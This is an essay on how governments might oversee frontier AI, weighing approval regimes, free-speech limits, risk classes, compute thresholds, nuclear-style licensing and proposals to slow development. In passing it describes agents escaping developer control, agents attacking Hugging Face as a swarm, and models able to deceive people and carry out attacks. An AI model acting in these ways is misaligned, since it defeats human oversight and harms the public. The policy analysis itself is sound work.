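An American authority can't refuse a model whose developer never asks for permission. Epoch AI estimates that foreign and open-weight models trail the leading ones by about four months. If that is right and the authority refuses a dangerous American model, criminals may be able to download a similar one about four months later.

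American companies could also lose their lead during a long review. An American model would reach the public about two months ahead of its foreign rivals after a 60-day review, but two months behind them after a six-month review. The developer could still use the model internally, but its customers might switch to a rival.

Approval would still help, because four months is enough time to repair a lot of software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. It is far too little time to prepare hospitals for a new disease. The gap between leaders and followers might also grow if the most capable models stayed private, because some followers train their models on the leading models' answers. Epoch's figure describes general ability, so the gap could be longer or shorter for biology or hacking.

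Regulators also have some power over foreign developers. Drug companies in Switzerland and India follow the FDA's rules because they want American customers. Similarly, the United States could require any developer that sells access to its models there to get approval, and forbid American cloud companies to host unapproved models. This would stop most businesses from using unapproved models, but not someone who had downloaded the weights and was willing to break the law.

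How well domestic approval protects people depends on the danger. It would mostly delay a terrorist who can choose any model. It would protect more against accidents with the most capable systems, such as agents that escape their developer's control, because the leading developers will probably have those systems first. A developer four months behind might then learn from an accident, or from the safeguards that prevented one. To address the remaining risk, governments would need international agreements and a way to check that other countries were complying.

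### Whether a model is speech

In the United States, approval also faces a constitutional objection. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that blocks speech before it occurs. Out of Control argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech, as is done for drugs, would be a prior restraint.

The Supreme Court set strict conditions for such rules in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that reviewed films before cinemas could show them. The censor had to bear the burden of proof, act quickly and obtain a prompt decision from a court. The usual form of approval for AI models would instead keep a model off the market until its developer proved it safe, which would probably be unlawful if judges treated models like films.

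It isn't clear whether courts would treat a rule requiring approval before an AI model's release as a prior restraint on speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that a licensing rule for exporting it was a prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Other judges have accepted that code can be speech but let the government regulate what it does when it runs. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

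Supporters of approval can therefore reply that they want to regulate conduct, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, and not a model's opinions or politics. This is a good reply for hacking and for agents that evade control, but it is weaker for biological weapons, where the danger lies in what the model tells someone. Even so, in 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case a few months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

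AI Now Institute suggests that a law could control the sale of AI products rather than their marketing, which would raise fewer free-speech problems. But such a law would not cover a developer that gives away its model weights.

A law would probably have the best chance of surviving a court challenge if it named a few dangerous abilities, did not cover the opinions a model expresses, and required the authority to persuade a judge by a short deadline. Putting the burden of proof on the government would protect developers from political censorship, but the government would often lose with today's tests.

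## Oversight that increases with the danger

Even a fast and lawful approval system would waste effort on a model with no dangerous abilities. Many people therefore see the choice between approval and disclosure as a matter of degree. A government could rely on disclosure for models that can do little harm and require approval for the few that could do a lot of harm. The FDA has regulated medical devices in roughly this way since 1976.

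### Three classes of device

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes with increasingly strict controls: Class I includes bandages, Class II many infusion pumps, and Class III pacemakers. Most Class I devices are exempt from review before sale, most Class II devices need a "premarket notification", and most Class III devices need approval, according to NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024). The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. One group of researchers proposed sorting AI products into similar classes, with the heaviest duties only for the riskiest.

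A company that files a notification must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and wait for the FDA to agree. An AI version might require a developer to show that a new model is no more dangerous than one the authority has already examined. The NTIA thought notification could suit AI systems of limited risk, though it might slow or discourage development.

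Such comparisons can go wrong when companies chain them together. The FDA cleared an artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL, because it resembled earlier hips. Researchers later traced the comparisons back through 95 devices and more than fifty years, and found that some of those devices had left the market because they failed too often. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 people had received them. An AI authority could avoid such chains by comparing each new model with a fixed reference model.

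The FDA also puts a device in Class III automatically if nothing like it is on the market, unless the company persuades the agency that a lower class is enough. Most proposals for AI instead leave a model in the lightest class until it crosses some threshold.

Two people could both support a law with three classes even if one thinks no current model is dangerous enough for Class III and the other thinks five are. They would disagree about how dangerous the models are, which evidence can at least partly settle.

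### Four ways to sort models

A pacemaker is easy to classify because its purpose and the consequences of its failure are well known. AI models are harder to classify, and legislators have tried sorting them by training compute, company size, capabilities, and use.

Training compute is the easiest to check. For most language models, the number of training operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, so the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but California's law wouldn't cover it.

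Now suppose another company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on the same amount of text, much of it written by the larger model, and then gives it extra practice at hacking. Training takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds, but the model could be better at hacking than the larger one. A developer could also remove everything about biology and hacking from a huge model's training data and still face the strictest duties. The EU allows for such mistakes by letting a developer argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute, and by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold.

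A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ training operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

Company size measures who can afford to comply. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and are also large, with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt, even if its model could hack into banks. A retailer that earned $600 million from AI and trained a mediocre shopping assistant with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered.

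Measured capability is the closest to the danger, but nobody knows it for certain until the model exists, and the tests are unreliable. A model might fail a test of virus design because the testers gave it no laboratory software, then succeed when a customer connects it to some. Another might pass a biology exam from memory but be unable to help a beginner do laboratory work. Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense than one based on compute.

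OpenAI has proposed a general measure of capability called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A lower score is better. Suppose that a model, predicting one word at a time, gives the next four words in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

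OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and developers can track it during training, though they would have to agree on which text to use and how to count words. But it is a poor measure of particular dangers. If a developer leaves virology out of the training data, the score on ordinary text will hardly change, although the model will be much less useful to a bioterrorist. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far better at long tasks without improving its predictions.

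The last option is to sort models by conditions of use, such as whether they have internet access, work unsupervised or have public weights. This can distinguish a chatbot from a thousand copies of the same model running overnight. The FDA's classes also depend partly on a device's intended use, which its manufacturer declares. But a criminal who plans to attack a hospital with a coding assistant won't declare that use, and the hospital's own chatbot might seem high-risk even if it only books appointments.

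Combining measures changes which models are wrongly covered or exempted. Anthropic's framework applies only when both the compute and size thresholds are met, so a dangerous model that falls below either one is exempt. Requiring only one threshold to be met would cover the start-up but also many harmless models. It would probably be better to use the measures in sequence. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should serve as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Test results and conditions of use could then determine how strict the duties are, and the authority could call in a small model for review if it showed alarming abilities.

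### Stricter for some models, or stricter later

Device classes are strict for some products and lenient for others at the same time. People who want oversight to increase with the danger often mean instead that the law as a whole should become stricter as AI advances. A government could do either without the other, by writing three permanent classes or by giving every frontier developer the same duties and tightening them each year.

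Dario Amodei's plan is mainly of the second kind, moving from disclosure to tests like those for aircraft. In June 2026 he added that the most powerful systems might later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which threaten humanity and not just public safety, and that this could happen "relatively soon". He didn't describe the controls he would want then, because he thought it was too early to design them.

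Anthropic's framework gives two reasons for starting with lighter enforcement and revisiting it: models will become more capable, and there will be more qualified evaluators. These reasons could conflict if models become very dangerous while evaluators are still scarce. The framework doesn't settle whether lawmakers should then tighten the law or wait for more evaluators.

A legislature could avoid some of this by writing the strictest class into law before any model belongs in it. Developers of more dangerous models would then face stricter duties as soon as those models appeared, without a new vote. Amodei's objection to early rules still applies, since lawmakers in 2026 can't know the right tests for 2029. But they could decide which agency chooses the tests and whether a model can be released before the agency has chosen them.

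A weak federal law that overrode state laws could also prevent oversight from becoming stricter, because states couldn't add to it as the danger grew. Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, so that states can go further in most areas. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* contrasts this with an Anthropic draft bill reported in October, which would have overridden state laws.

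### What nuclear-style controls would involve

Nuclear law controls who may possess dangerous material. The nearest equivalent for AI would begin by requiring a developer to have one licence to start a large training run and another to hold the finished weights. Cloud companies would have to check a customer's licence before renting out enough chips for such a run, much as a plutonium supplier checks the recipient's. Anyone who received a copy of the weights, including an outside evaluator, would also need a licence.

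Publishing the weights of a model in this class would therefore be illegal. Some people who want strict rules for frontier models would object. OpenAI's Lehane, for example, wants mandatory national rules but warns against turning them into "open-weights policy by another name". The objection is weaker if the class contains only models that could threaten humanity, because nobody should be able to download the weights of such a model.

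Amodei already proposed part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which would let governments block training and internal use as well as releases. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, called this "something close to a license to train". It is close to a license, but training would go ahead without prior approval unless the agency stopped it in time.

The next requirement would be physical security. Guards and fences matter less for weights than for plutonium, because a thief can copy weights over a network. One defence is to limit how much data can leave the building. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, a thief needs 200 days to copy them. But a popular model that gives a billion answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, has to send out 2 terabytes daily, so the limit would work best for a model with few users.

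Some companies have started on this voluntarily. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company also requires staff to use tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Under nuclear-style rules, an agency would specify which attackers such a cluster had to withstand, presumably including foreign intelligence services and bribed employees, and send people to try to break in.

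Inspection between countries would be the hardest part. Governments could declare their large data centres, and inspectors could count the chips and check records of how they were used. A chip common in 2024 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 of them about three months. That many chips are hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

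Inspectors would also have no stable threshold like the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. An inspection agreement would therefore have to lower its threshold every year or two and cover more data centres each time.

The politics would differ too, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, while the most important AI inspections would be in the United States and China, which lead the field. Arms-control treaties between rivals are a better precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites while the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. But those inspectors could count missiles, which can't be copied the way AI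 models can. So far the United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than letting inspectors into data centres.

In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. The coalition's offer might persuade a country that needs American chips, but it would do less to persuade China, which has been building its own chip industry partly because of American export controls.

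Even if all of this worked, it would address only some of the dangers. People could use a guarded model without holding its weights, just as most people use electricity from nuclear power stations without touching uranium. Guarding the weights would help prevent theft, and the licence to train would help prevent loss of control. Neither measure would stop a customer from asking the model how to make a virus, so the safeguards on its answers would still have to work.

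### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Thresholds give developers a reason to stay just below them, or to say that they have. OpenAI would have the leading developers agree on shared thresholds. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building a more powerful system, starting with the ability to reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI's proposal gives the government no specific role. Amodei would let a qualified agency, such as the federal testing centre CAISSI, set the thresholds and block models that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. He hasn't proposed any figures for the thresholds.

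Developers sometimes disclose that they have crossed a risk threshold. By late November, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. The evaluator METR reported that the company's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because of its own AI. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, so outsiders had to trust METR and the company.

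In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but asks who would decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. This is a strong objection to letting developers classify their own models, but it applies less to an agency that can run its own tests. Agency officials, however, may put a model in the strictest class to avoid blame. The law could require the agency to publish its reasons and let the developer appeal, with the model staying in the higher class until the appeal is decided.

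### Whether law can keep up, and the calls to slow down

Anthropic's framework would have an agency review at least once a year which developers are covered. AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could complete tasks nearly six times as long by the next annual review. An agency that could change its thresholds at any time would keep up better, but developers would find it less predictable. Congress is even slower than an agency. It hadn't enacted the aircraft-style tests proposed in June when Amodei asked in November for a government power over training.

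The alternative is to slow the technology down, as Amodei called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

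When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive people and carry out attacks, so he thought an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the risk. He wants developers to keep training models, but more slowly. He opposes a complete halt partly because it might let authoritarian states get ahead.

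His plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. The second may need the government's help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

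Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding models would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not address accidents inside the companies or AI that speeds up AI research.

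In November Amodei suggested a more specific "speed limit". For 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. The effect would depend on how much the new model speeds up research. If it makes researchers twice as fast and they could finish the next model in 120 days with its help, working without it for the first 60 days would lengthen that to 150 days. If it makes them ten times as fast and they could finish in 12 days, the same restriction would lengthen that to 66 days. The rule would have little effect on ordinary progress but would greatly slow the runaway progress that Amodei fears. It would be hard to separate safety work from other research, since a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

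Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the 120-day project by about a week. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Whether duties ever loosen

Every step in Amodei's sequence is stricter than the one before. If oversight is meant to match the danger, it should also become lighter when the danger falls. A model that can find flaws in old software is less of a threat once people have fixed them, and better vaccines would make a model's knowledge of viruses less dangerous.

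Governments sometimes relax rules like these. In 2017 the FDA exempted about 1,000 types of Class II device from notification, after Congress told it to look for candidates. In 1996 an American company needed a licence to sell a civilian buyer in China a computer that could do more than 7 billion operations a second. By 2002 the limit had risen to 190 billion, because ordinary computers had exceeded the old limit.

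Both changes required somebody to act, and officials who fear blame have little reason to act on their own. A law could instead make each threshold expire after two years unless the agency justified it again. Altman expects OpenAI's proposed limits to rise as confidence in safety grows, but raising them needs evidence too. If companies can raise the limits whenever they feel more confident, the limits won't restrain them for long.

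### Whether waiting for evidence means acting too late

The main danger of tightening rules step by step is that it might take a catastrophe to show that the next step is needed. With hacking, Mythos Preview showed what a model could do before anyone had used it to shut down a power grid, and defenders had some time to respond. Waiting for evidence may be riskier in biology. Amodei himself notes that attackers have a strong advantage there and that the harm could be much greater.

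A government can act before harm occurs. The FDA puts pacemakers in Class III because of what would happen if one failed. An AI authority could likewise act on evidence of a model's capabilities, if it set its thresholds low enough to leave time to prepare.

Suppose that a model able to complete 100-hour hacking tasks would need a heavily guarded data centre, and that building one takes 18 months. At the rate AISI estimated, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time, so the rules would have to require construction to start when models could complete tasks of about 7 hours. Many models that passed this threshold would be harmless, and the trend might stop before any reached 100 hours.

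False alarms matter less if the early duties are to prepare rather than to hold models back. The government could train inspectors, test the security of data centres and negotiate with other countries well before it needed to forbid anything. If the danger never arrived, the government would have wasted some money, but nobody would have gone without a useful model.
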